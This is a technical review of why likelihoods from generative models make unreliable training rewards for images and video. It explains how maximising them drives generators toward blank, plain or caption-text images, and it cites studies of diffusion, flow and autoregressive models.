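# Limits of Using Generative Model Likelihoods as Rewards for Images, Video and Other Non-Text Outputs

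## Which scores are likelihoods and how they become rewards

A generative model learns from a large collection of texts, images, videos or recordings to produce new examples of the same kind. Many can also score an existing example, using either the probability they assign to it or, for a picture, the probability they assign to a caption given that picture. This probability can serve as a reward, a score that further training is meant to increase, and it needs no human labels. Image and video generators have been trained for longer on related scores, such as predicted human ratings, and much of what people expect from likelihood rewards outside text is based on that experience.

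Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, trained the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise a score of this sort. They had it make 16 pictures for each prompt, added random noise to each picture, and measured how accurately the same generator could recover the noise. Pictures with accurate recovery got a high reward, so training made similar pictures more frequent. Kim and Cho hoped this would produce realistic pictures that match their prompts, because the generator had learned from a huge number of real, captioned images, and they report gains in that direction with careful settings. But when they trained on every step of the generation process, the output easily collapsed into blank or textureless images, where the noise is very easy to find.

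The same reward can rise with or without a useful improvement in the outputs. Knowing what kind of number the score is helps in guessing which to expect.

### How a model assigns a probability

The simplest case is an autoregressive model, which builds its output one token at a time. A token is a fragment of a word or, in image models of this type, a code for a small piece of the picture. At each step the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of that product, is therefore a sum:

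log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of −4.6 nats, which is exact apart from rounding. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms. Base-two logarithms give the value in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Image models usually treat pixel values as continuous, so p(x) is a probability density. A density can exceed 1, so a log-likelihood can be positive, and rescaling the pixels changes its value. Normalizing flows, which turn noise into an image through a series of reversible steps, give an exact log-density and are trained to maximize it directly. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) first adds a little uniform noise to the pixel values, because real pixels take only whole-number values and a density is defined over continuous ones.

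Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models, which dominate image and video generation, are harder. Their training mixes a real image with noise in some proportion and teaches a network to undo the mixing. To generate, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Many different paths from noise could end at the same image, and the image's likelihood is an integral over all of them, which is intractable, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

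log p(x₀) ≥ E[ log p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) − log q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ]

Here x₀ is the image and x₁ to x_T are increasingly noisy versions of it. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes p as the learned reverse process and q as the known process that adds the noise. The gap between the two sides is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the right-hand side can't exceed the left.

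For a diffusion model, the bound on the likelihood (the ELBO) becomes a weighted average of denoising errors over different noise levels, plus constants, so a low denoising error can stand in for a high likelihood. Kim and Cho mix noise ε into the image's compressed code z₀ as (1 − t)z₀ + tε, for several values of t and eight draws of noise. They compute the mean squared error of the recovered noise and use −log(error + a small constant) as the score. This score is only a proxy for the ELBO because it takes the logarithm of the error and weights all noise levels equally.

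Flow models have an exact formula for the likelihood, which follows the image back to its starting noise and adds up how much the model stretches or squeezes space along the way. According to *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the computation for each step of the path grows with the square of the number of dimensions, which rules the formula out for high-resolution video. Estimators that need less computation exist for small images.

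Because log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, researchers divide by the number of dimensions D (pixels times colour channels) and report bits per dimension, which *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) writes as the average of −log p(x) / (D log 2). A lower value means the image is more probable. Small differences in this score correspond to large differences in density. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits in total, which makes one image nearly two billion times as dense as the other. *StAD* (2026) compared two estimators on images of this size, and their averages differed by about 0.07 bits per dimension, or some 150 nats per image. The ranking matters more for a reward, and the two estimators ranked 2,048 images similarly, with a correlation of about 0.98.

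Researchers normally average bits per dimension over test images to evaluate a model. Using the score as a reward means holding the model fixed and evaluating individual images instead. A score that works well for evaluating models isn't guaranteed to work well for evaluating images. Even for models, the score is only loosely related to sample quality, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) notes that a model with an excellent log-likelihood can produce poor samples.

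### Four kinds of score

**Output likelihood** is the probability or density of the output itself, log p(x). Text-to-image generators take a prompt c, so they strictly give log p(x|c), which is still a likelihood of the picture. In practice the prompt may hardly matter. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) computed Kim and Cho's score with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and the two versions correlated at 0.999 among pictures made for the same prompt.

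**Conditional likelihood**, log p(c|x), is the log-probability of some words given the output, rather than of the output given the words. In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) fed video frames of a simulated robot arm into a language model through a small connecting network and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the instruction. An instruction to pick up a cup should be less probable if the robot picks up a plate instead.

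The yes-token score is a short version of the same idea. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) ask a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) whether an image shows what the caption describes, and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. *DEPICT* (2026) uses the same question for part of its score. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ask whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)) as the reward. The score from RewardDance, a reward model for image generators, also comes from an answer token.

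Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of likelihood:

log p(x|c) − log p(x) = log p(c|x) − log p(c)

The left side of the equation measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the picture. A generator that runs with and without a prompt can estimate this from its denoising errors. Lee and colleagues base their reward on the difference between the errors in the two cases. They treat the equation only as motivation, because each error gives a bound, and the difference between two bounds need not itself be a bound.

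**CLIP score** comes from CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. CLIP turns the image and the text each into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This cosine measures similarity, although CLIP's training gives it a formal link to conditional likelihood.

**Aesthetic and preference scores** predict what people like. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model that runs on CLIP's image features. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, according to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced those ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts, and the predictor's scores reflect a particular taste. When the researchers ran it on a large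 collection of paintings, Edouard Cortès's paintings had a median score of 7.09 and Picasso's had 5.51, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

Preference models such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward learn from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. The model gives each image a score r, and the probability that a person prefers image 1 is sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), so an image that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) lists the datasets behind such models, from 25,000 pairs for the first HPS to 1.17 million for HPSv3 itself. Training uses the likelihood of a person's choice rather than the likelihood of an image, and the shared term may cause confusion.

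| Score | What the number is | What the scorer learned from | Is it a likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output likelihood | Log-probability or log-density of the output, with or without the prompt | Large collections of images, videos or text, often with captions | Yes, of the output; in diffusion models usually a bound or a stand-in |
| Conditional likelihood, including yes-token scores | Probability (or its logarithm) of a caption, instruction or answer, given the output | Text, and images paired with captions, questions and answers | Yes, of the words |
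| CLIP score | Cosine similarity of an image and a text | Web images and their captions | No |
| Aesthetic and preference scores | Predicted rating, or a score whose differences predict human choices | Human ratings; human choices between pairs of images | No, not of the output |

CLIP scores and aesthetic or preference scores are not likelihoods of the output. Most experience with training image generators on learned scores comes from these two kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about likelihood rewards, which differ in important ways. One difference is that the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so a model can't assign high likelihood to everything. CLIP and aesthetic scores have no such limit. Neither do yes-token scores, because their probabilities add up to 1 over the possible answers for each image, so every image could score 0.99.

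### How a score trains a generator

Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy. The basic loop has three steps: the policy produces some outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring outputs more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Black and colleagues brought this loop to diffusion models by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The likelihood of a whole image is out of reach, but a single step is a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to compute. Their update follows the average of

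r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

where r is the reward of the finished image and ∇ is the direction in which the parameters should move to make that step more probable. The scorer can be a black box. One of their rewards was simply the size of the compressed image file.

A widely used variant is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and each output's reward becomes an advantage, its distance from the group's average divided by the standard deviation:

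Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Any term that is equal for all outputs of a prompt drops out, such as log p(c) in Bayes' rule. If the estimates were exact, the contrast between the two output likelihoods would therefore rank pictures within a group exactly as log p(c|x) does. Small differences can also count as much as large ones. Rewards of 4.002, 4.004, 4.004 and 4.006 give the same four advantages. Lee and colleagues note that Flow-GRPO, the common version for flow models, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces this effect.

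If the scorer is a neural network, the generator can be trained more directly. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) calculates how each pixel should change to raise the score and passes that signal back into the generator. This extracts more information from each image, but it also gives the training process detailed information about the scorer's errors. Hong and colleagues relay an earlier conjecture that this makes direct methods more prone to exploiting those errors.

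Most of these methods can include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally the generator as it was before this training. The goal is then to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. As Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, state, the ideal solution is

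π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × exp(R(x) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model. With β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by 2.7, and with β = 0.1 by about 22,000. The penalty doesn't make the reward any more accurate. It limits how far the policy will go in pursuit of it, and outputs that the reference model practically never produces stay rare unless their reward is very large.

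Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Hong and colleagues use a similar definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy worsens performance on the true objective. Under either definition, reward hacking can't be identified from the outputs alone, because it depends on what the designers wanted. When Black and colleagues rewarded small file sizes, their generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. This was not reward hacking, because small files were the goal. Kim and Cho's blank images came from a similar drift toward simplicity, but they wanted faithful pictures, so they rightly call the result reward hacking.

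### Likelihood inside the training algorithm

Papers on this kind of training usually mention likelihoods as part of the update, not as rewards, because an update that makes good outputs more probable has to track how probable they are. In GRPO, the key quantity is the ratio π_new(x) / π_old(x), which measures how much an update has changed the probability of an existing output, and the reward comes from a separate source.

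Choi and colleagues, in a study also listed for ICLR 2026, examined how best to estimate that quantity. One method adds up the log-probabilities of all the denoising steps that led to the image. Another uses the ELBO, computed from the finished image alone. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the ELBO estimator mattered more than the choice of training objective. It raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours, about 4.6 times as efficiently as Flow-GRPO. GenEval uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. Peng and colleagues do the same for robot videos, estimating the ratio as exp(old denoising error − new denoising error), while the reward comes from a separate model trained on more than 235,000 preference comparisons.

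These results are good evidence that the denoising error can be used to compare the likelihood of the same image under two versions of a model, but they are not evidence that it works as a reward. The estimate in Choi and colleagues' work is accurate up to a constant that may depend on the image. This constant cancels when the image stays the same, but it may not cancel in a reward, which compares different images under one model.

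### The appeal where no checker exists

In mathematics and programming, a reward can come from checking whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, describe how such verifiable rewards remove both the cost of collecting human preferences and their subjectivity. Only some properties of an image can be checked this way. An object detector can count the apples and a text reader can check the spelling on a sign, but no program verifies that a picture is good. Lubana and colleagues make the same point with the example of a coffee-making robot, since it is hard to write a formula for what makes a cup of coffee good.

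Human preference data fill the gap but take many human judgments to collect. Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 people judge each pair of images in most of their dataset, and each new medium or task needs its own collection. Likelihoods require no human judgments. Kim and Cho, following earlier work that rewarded language models for their own certainty, used only a list of prompts, with the generator as its own scorer. Likelihoods also give a graded signal. A success check on a robot gives no signal until the task is done, whereas the probability of the instruction can change with every frame. Lubana and colleagues prefer the likelihood for this reason, though they did not train a policy with it.

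Using output likelihoods as rewards saves the work of collecting human judgements of the outputs. However, a higher likelihood only means that the image has a higher density under a model of its training data, which doesn't show whether anyone would prefer it. A higher preference score is at least a prediction that people would choose the new image.

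## What theory predicts when a likelihood is maximised

The two kinds of likelihood reward favour different outputs. A generator that maximizes output likelihood, log p(x), should drift toward plain, empty or static outputs. A generator that maximizes conditional likelihood, log p(c|x), should exaggerate the evidence for the caption c. The result may be an image that almost never occurs, or even a picture of the caption written out as text. Both predictions apply even if the scorer's likelihoods are accurate.

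### The most probable output and the typical ones

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 and is flipped 1,000 times. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every flip. Its log-probability is 1,000 ln 0.6, or about −511 nats. A particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails has a log-probability of 600 ln 0.6 + 400 ln 0.4, or about −673 nats. The difference is 400 ln 1.5, or about 162 nats, so the all-heads sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable.

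If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but nobody will ever see it. Only one sequence has 1,000 heads, while about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ have exactly 600, and about 95% of runs have between 570 and 630 heads. The single most probable output is called the mode. The outputs whose log-probability is close to the average form the typical set, and nearly all samples come from that set.

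Densities behave in the same way. Take an "image" of D independent values, each from a standard bell curve. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(D/2) ln 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. The density is highest where every value is zero. In a sample, each squared value averages 1, so ‖x‖² is close to D and the sample lies about D/2 nats below the mode. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, D is 12,288 and the gap is 6,144 nats. Samples vary around this figure by only about 78 nats. They lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √D from the centre, as *StressDream* (2026) describes, which is 111 in this case. The centre has the highest density but hardly any volume.

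The image with the highest likelihood under a model can be one that the model never generates. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a bell curve centred on a uniform grey image. That image has the highest density, but every sample is heavily speckled. They also recall a model of clothing pictures that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although it never generated one.

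Rewarding outputs for a typical log-likelihood instead of the highest one would not fix this. An image whose values are all 1 has ‖x‖² = D, so its log-density is typical, but it is still a single flat tone. A typical sample must also match the distribution in many other statistics.

### What training converges to

Let q be the policy's distribution over outputs. With log p(x) as the reward, training maximizes the average E_q[log p(x)]. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the best q puts all its probability on the mode. A policy optimized without limit would produce the grey image every time.

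Adding the policy's entropy H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)], which measures how spread out its outputs are, changes the solution:

E_q[log p(x)] + H(q) = −KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence is zero only when q equals p, so maximising this objective recovers the whole distribution. Escontrela and colleagues use the identity to justify an exploration bonus. The bonus must have a weight of exactly 1 to recover p, since a weight of τ gives a distribution proportional to p raised to the power 1/τ. With the full bonus, training is useful only if the policy starts out different from the scorer. A generator that scores itself already has q = p, so it would have nothing to learn. Any gain from self-scoring must therefore come from moving away from the original distribution.

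Image training more often uses a KL penalty. The ideal solution in the previous section was π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β), up to a constant. If the reward is log p(x) and the reference is the same model p, this becomes

π*(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(log p(x) / β) = p(x)^(1 + 1/β)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves this result for language models. The penalty −β KL(q ‖ p) equals β H(q) + β E_q[log p(x)]. The first term is an entropy bonus, but the second adds to the reward for likelihood, so the exponent stays above 1 for every finite β and the penalty does not restore p.

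With β = 1 the exponent is 2. Squaring the bell-curve density halves its variance, so samples move from a distance of 111 from the mode to 78, and from 6,144 nats below the mode to 3,072. The old and new samples lie in separate shells, each only about one unit thick, so the original model would practically never produce the images the new policy makes. For the coin, the expected number of heads rises from 600 to 692, about six standard deviations.

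A penalty that looks strong can therefore be weak in high dimensions. In the bell-curve example, the average log-density rises by D / (2(1 + β)) nats. Keeping that rise within the natural spread of 78 nats requires a β of about 77, and the required value grows with the square root of D. Dividing the log-likelihood by D makes even a small β a strong penalty, so that a β of 0.01 gives an exponent of only 1.008. A reported β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, and GRPO makes this harder by rescaling the rewards during training.

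### Why the mode of an image model should be plain

The coin and the bell curve have plain modes by construction. For real images, the argument depends on how many different versions of a scene are possible. A field of grass has an enormous number of possible appearances, and the probability the model gives to fields of grass is spread across all of them. A blank wall has far fewer, so each can have a higher density even if walls are rarer than fields. In video, a still scene makes the next frame almost certain given the last one, so maximising likelihood favours static clips.

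Tomihari and Sato prove that, compared with sharpening each token's probabilities separately, the power distribution gives more weight to tokens after which the rest of the sequence is more predictable. An image generator that works token by token should therefore give more weight to early tokens that make the rest of the picture simple.

A small amount of bad data can make a bad output the mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one of 10 bad texts replaces the abstract with probability ε. Each good abstract then has probability (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text has probability ε/10. Even if a model has learned the data perfectly, its mode is a bad text unless ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. For a sentence with only 20 correct translations, the threshold would be a third. Blank or corrupted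 files in an image collection could have the same effect, because the variety among good images is enormous.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the exact modes of real language models. The mode was an empty text for 57.7% of the sentences they gave a Chinese–English translation model and for 70.7% of their prompts to LLaMA-7B. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions that have a single answer, which fits the explanation from variety. However, when they fixed a translation's length and that length was sufficient, the most probable text was nearly always fluent and relevant. High likelihood and high quality can therefore go together once outputs that are too short are ruled out. For images, someone would first have to find the property to fix, and plainness is a matter of degree.

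Maximizing likelihood also removes some kinds of error. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical story has about ten mistakes, but the most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled in any particular way. Distorted hands and stray marks may be like spelling mistakes, since they can take many forms. If so, mild sharpening could improve pictures before stronger sharpening leaves them empty, which would fit the gains that Kim and Cho reported with careful settings.

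A formula describes when the improvement should stop. Write α for the exponent, 1 + 1/β, and r(x) for the true quality of an output. Then

d/dα E[r(x)] = Cov(r(x), log p(x))

with both the average and the covariance taken under the current power distribution. A little more sharpening helps as long as the more probable outputs, among those the policy now makes, are also the better ones. Tomihari and Sato use this covariance to characterize the gain in true reward. Its sign can change as the policy moves, so a good correlation between likelihood and quality before training only supports the first part of training.

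Real training differs from this theory in two main ways, with opposite effects. First, optimisation is limited. The best of 16 samples from the 64-by-64 bell curve has a log-likelihood about 140 nats above the average, only 2% of the way to the mode. Early updates therefore compare ordinary images with each other, and stopping early can avoid the collapse. Second, real models' density estimates are least reliable far from the training data, and a search for high likelihoods tends to find images whose likelihood is overestimated. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) reports blank, cartoon-like and blurry images at very high likelihoods, although the training data contained no cartoons.

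### Conditional likelihood and exaggerated evidence

Rearranged, the Bayes' rule equation from the previous section becomes:

log p(c|x) = log p(x|c) − log p(x) + log p(c)

The first term favours images that are common among those with the caption, the second penalises images that are common in general, and log p(c) again does not affect which image scores highest. That image has the largest ratio p(x|c)/p(x), and it can be rare both among images with the caption and among images in general.

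The table below uses invented numbers for the caption "a dog", with p(c) = 0.01. Each row is a kind of image, and all images of one kind have the same p(c|x). The last three columns give the ideal policy's output when the reward is log p(c|x) and the KL penalty is relative to a generator that samples from p(x|c).

| Kind of image | p(x) | p(x\|c) | p(c\|x) | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.1 | Policy, β = 0.01 |
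|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a busy park | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 40% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| Close-up of a dog | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 56% | 70% | about 0% |
| Dog with exaggerated features | 0.0001 | 0.0095 | 0.95 | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| The words "a dog" on a card | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 2% | 18% | 98% |
| Everything else | 0.9758 | 0.0606 | 0.0006 | under 0.01% | about 0% | about 0% |

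The park scene is the most common kind of image captioned "a dog", but people might caption it in many other ways, so it is weak evidence for that caption. A moderate reward shifts the policy toward close-ups, which many users would welcome. A stronger reward shifts it to the card, which makes up under 1% of images with that caption.

A caption written in the image can be such strong evidence because a photograph rarely determines the exact words. A photo of a dog also fits "my puppy", "golden retriever" and "Sunday in the park", so the probability is split among them. An image that contains the caption can determine the wording. Suppose a model gives each word of a 20-word caption a probability of 0.2 given a matching photo, and 0.95 given an image containing the caption. The caption's log-likelihood is then about −32 nats with the photo and −1 nat with the written caption. This assumes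 that the model can read text in images and that captions in its training data often repeat that text.

The argument is weaker for yes-token scores, because "yes" competes only with other answers and not with other wordings of the caption. A realistic photo can already score close to 1. Words written in the image could still raise the score, but only if the model treats a written description as evidence that the image shows what is described.

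Conditional likelihood has an advantage over output likelihood because the probability of a caption can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0. In the table, the average reward starts at about −1.2 nats, so no policy can gain more than about 1.2. The ideal policy's KL penalty never exceeds its gain in reward, so with β = 1 its KL divergence from the original generator stays below about 1.2 nats. In the bell-curve example, output likelihood moves the policy by 1,187 nats at the same β. The limit on KL divergence is higher when captions are long, because the reward has more room to rise, and much higher when the penalty is weak.

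### What guidance suggests

Image generators already use classifier-free guidance, which has a similar aim but involves no training on a reward. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives the intended target as p(x) × p(c|x)^(1 + w), where w is the strength of the guidance. This is also the ideal policy for a conditional-likelihood reward with a KL penalty of weight β relative to the prompted generator, if w = 1/β. As w grows, the target narrows to the images with the highest p(c|x).

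The side effects of strong guidance look much like the prediction. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) reports that stronger guidance in Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced larger latent values (the numbers in an image's compressed code) and over-saturated pictures. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified model exactly and showed that guidance in this model magnifies class-specific features and concentrates samples around the output the generator produces from zero noise. They also found both effects in large image models, though the concentration was limited.

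This is only indirect evidence about rewards, because guided samples don't follow the distribution that guidance is meant to target. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for two classes that don't overlap. Every image in a class then has p(c|x) = 1, so the target distribution is the same at every guidance strength, yet guided samples crowd toward the edge farthest from the other class. They also show that strong enough guidance can push samples outside the data if the network's predictions contain any error. An exact conditional-likelihood reward would cause neither effect in that example.

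Moderate guidance is also standard because it improves pictures. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) notes that guidance overshoots and produces a narrower distribution than that of the real data, without apparent harm to the images. Exaggerating the evidence somewhat is evidently useful, so the prediction of failure applies to strong optimization.

### The link to CLIP

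In each training batch, CLIP has to pick out the right image for each caption and the right caption for each image. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived the best possible score for a task of this kind. If one image in the batch comes from p(x|c) and the others come from p(x), the probability that image i is the right one is

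[p(xᵢ|c) / p(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ|c) / p(xⱼ)]

The best score is therefore the logarithm of p(x|c)/p(x), however many wrong images there are. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that matching in one direction leaves the score open up to a function of one of the two inputs. CLIP matches in both directions, which leaves only a single constant, as Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*:

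best score(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))] + constant

This equals log p(c|x) − log p(c) plus the constant. For a fixed prompt, a perfect CLIP score would therefore rank images exactly as p(c|x) does, so theory again predicts that maximising it will produce images that exaggerate the evidence for the prompt, possibly by including written text.

The real score only approximates the ideal one. Uesaka and colleagues note that training may not find the optimum and that a similarity between two vectors can't represent every possible ratio. Poole and colleagues show that the estimate of shared information from this loss can't exceed log K for a batch of K pairs, or 10.4 nats for 32,768 pairs. The ideal score doesn't depend on K, but in practice the loss provides little further training signal once the right caption scores clearly higher than every other caption in the batch. Training therefore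 does little to separate strong evidence from overwhelming evidence, which is the distinction that matters most when a generator maximizes the score.

The loss also involves only images and captions from the training data, so it doesn't control the score of an image unlike any of them. A generator may find such images that score highly but are unrelated to the caption. These failures, which the ideal formula can't predict, make the real score easier to exploit than the theory suggests.

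### Densities depend on the coordinates

Output likelihood has a further problem with images. Rescaling the pixels shifts every log-density equally, but an uneven change of coordinates can also reorder the images. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching spreads the same probability over more volume and lowers the density.

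Suppose every stored pixel value v between 0 and 1 is equally probable, so that all images have the same density. If we instead describe the same images by the brightness of the light that a screen emits, which is roughly v², the density becomes 1/(2v), which is higher for dark pixels. For a 64-by-64 colour image, the log-density of a uniform picture at v = 0.25 is then higher than that of one at v = 0.75 by 12,288 × ln 3, or about 13,500 nats. The pictures and their frequencies haven't changed, but a policy that maximizes density would now make dark images.

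Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove a much more general result in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For practically any ranking of the possible inputs, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density follow that ranking, even when the model is perfect. No coordinate system is mathematically the correct one, although those used in practice are less contrived, and pixel values do have some relation to what people see.

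Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed latent code, so their denoising errors reflect density in the latent space, where the autoencoder has stretched some regions and squeezed others. Latent and pixel likelihoods can therefore rank the same images differently. The change-of-variables formula can't convert one into the other exactly, because compression loses information. Theory alone doesn't determine which would agree better with human judgement.

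Ratios of densities don't have this problem, because the stretching factor appears in both p(x|c) and p(x) and cancels. Conditional likelihood and the ideal CLIP score therefore don't depend on the coordinates. The KL divergence doesn't either, so the full entropy bonus restores the same distribution in any coordinates. The power distribution p^(1 + 1/β) does depend on the coordinates, so a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem.

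The stretching problem doesn't affect discrete text, because each sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the tokens doesn't change that probability. An image file with whole-number pixel values also has a probability in principle, but latent diffusion models don't calculate it. Le Lan and Dinh caution that discrete probabilities still depend on how the possibilities are divided, for example by the choice of tokens. Similarly, a picture's rank under an autoregressive image model depends partly on how finely the model's image codes distinguish pictures like it.

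## Which images generative models rate most likely

Scoring many images with one fixed model is a direct test of whether likelihood favours plain pictures. Researchers have run such tests for years, mostly in the hope that low likelihood would identify inputs unlike the training data. In most of these tests, simple images scored highest, even when they looked nothing like the training data. Likelihood identified unfamiliar inputs better when the inputs being compared were equally complex.

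### Good samples and good scores

An early warning came from Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. Take a model p with an excellent log-likelihood and a model q that produces only white noise. A mixture of the two that uses p just 1% of the time has the density

0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

A model that draws 1% of its samples from a good image model p and the rest from noise still gives any image a log-likelihood of at least log p(x) − log 100, so it loses at most 4.61 nats compared with p. This loss is negligible because different models can be thousands of nats apart even on colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels. Conversely, a model that stores its training images and adds imperceptible noise to them makes convincing pictures but assigns a very low likelihood to new photos.

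A reward has to rank images, and the mixture ranks real photos almost exactly as p does, because p(x) is far larger than q(x) on them. So it would be as good or bad a scorer as p, although nearly all the images it generates are worthless. The quality of a generator's samples is therefore weak evidence of how well it scores images.

### House numbers above dogs and trucks

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues made the problem well known with a test in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos of animals and vehicles. Then they computed the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photos the model had not seen and of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. The CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where lower means more probable.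 Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were more probable by about 3,300 bits per image on average, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10.

Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing (1.83 against 2.96 bits per dimension), and models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of object photos, rated house numbers as more likely than images from their own datasets. The effect also appeared in two other model families, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photos as more likely than house numbers.

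The asymmetry is a clue to the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic curve around the average image x₀, which is roughly the same for both collections. The expected advantage of another collection q over the training data p* is then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{ ∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*) }

Here Σ measures how far the images in a collection spread around x₀, and ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-density. With a single pixel, the right side is half the curvature times the difference in variance. If the log-density curves downward from the centre and the new images vary less than the training images, both factors are negative. Their product is positive, so the approximation predicts higher likelihoods for the new images. House numbers vary less than the training images, and for a simplified type of Glow, the approximation gives a positive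 result for them whatever the model's parameters are.

The formula also implies that an image becomes more likely if its pixel values move toward the middle of the range. Nalisnick and colleagues greyed the images in both collections, and the likelihood of both rose. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension. This result resembles the previous section's example of a bell curve centred on grey, but this model had learned from photographs.

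### Simple images and predictable pixels

House numbers differ from animals in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that simplicity is the reason. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested the role of simplicity more directly by scoring twelve image collections with models trained on CIFAR-10. Under PixelCNN++, which generates an image pixel by pixel, flat colours averaged 0.25 bits per dimension, handwritten digits 0.55, house numbers 1.19, unseen CIFAR-10 photos 2.21 and random noise 8.22.

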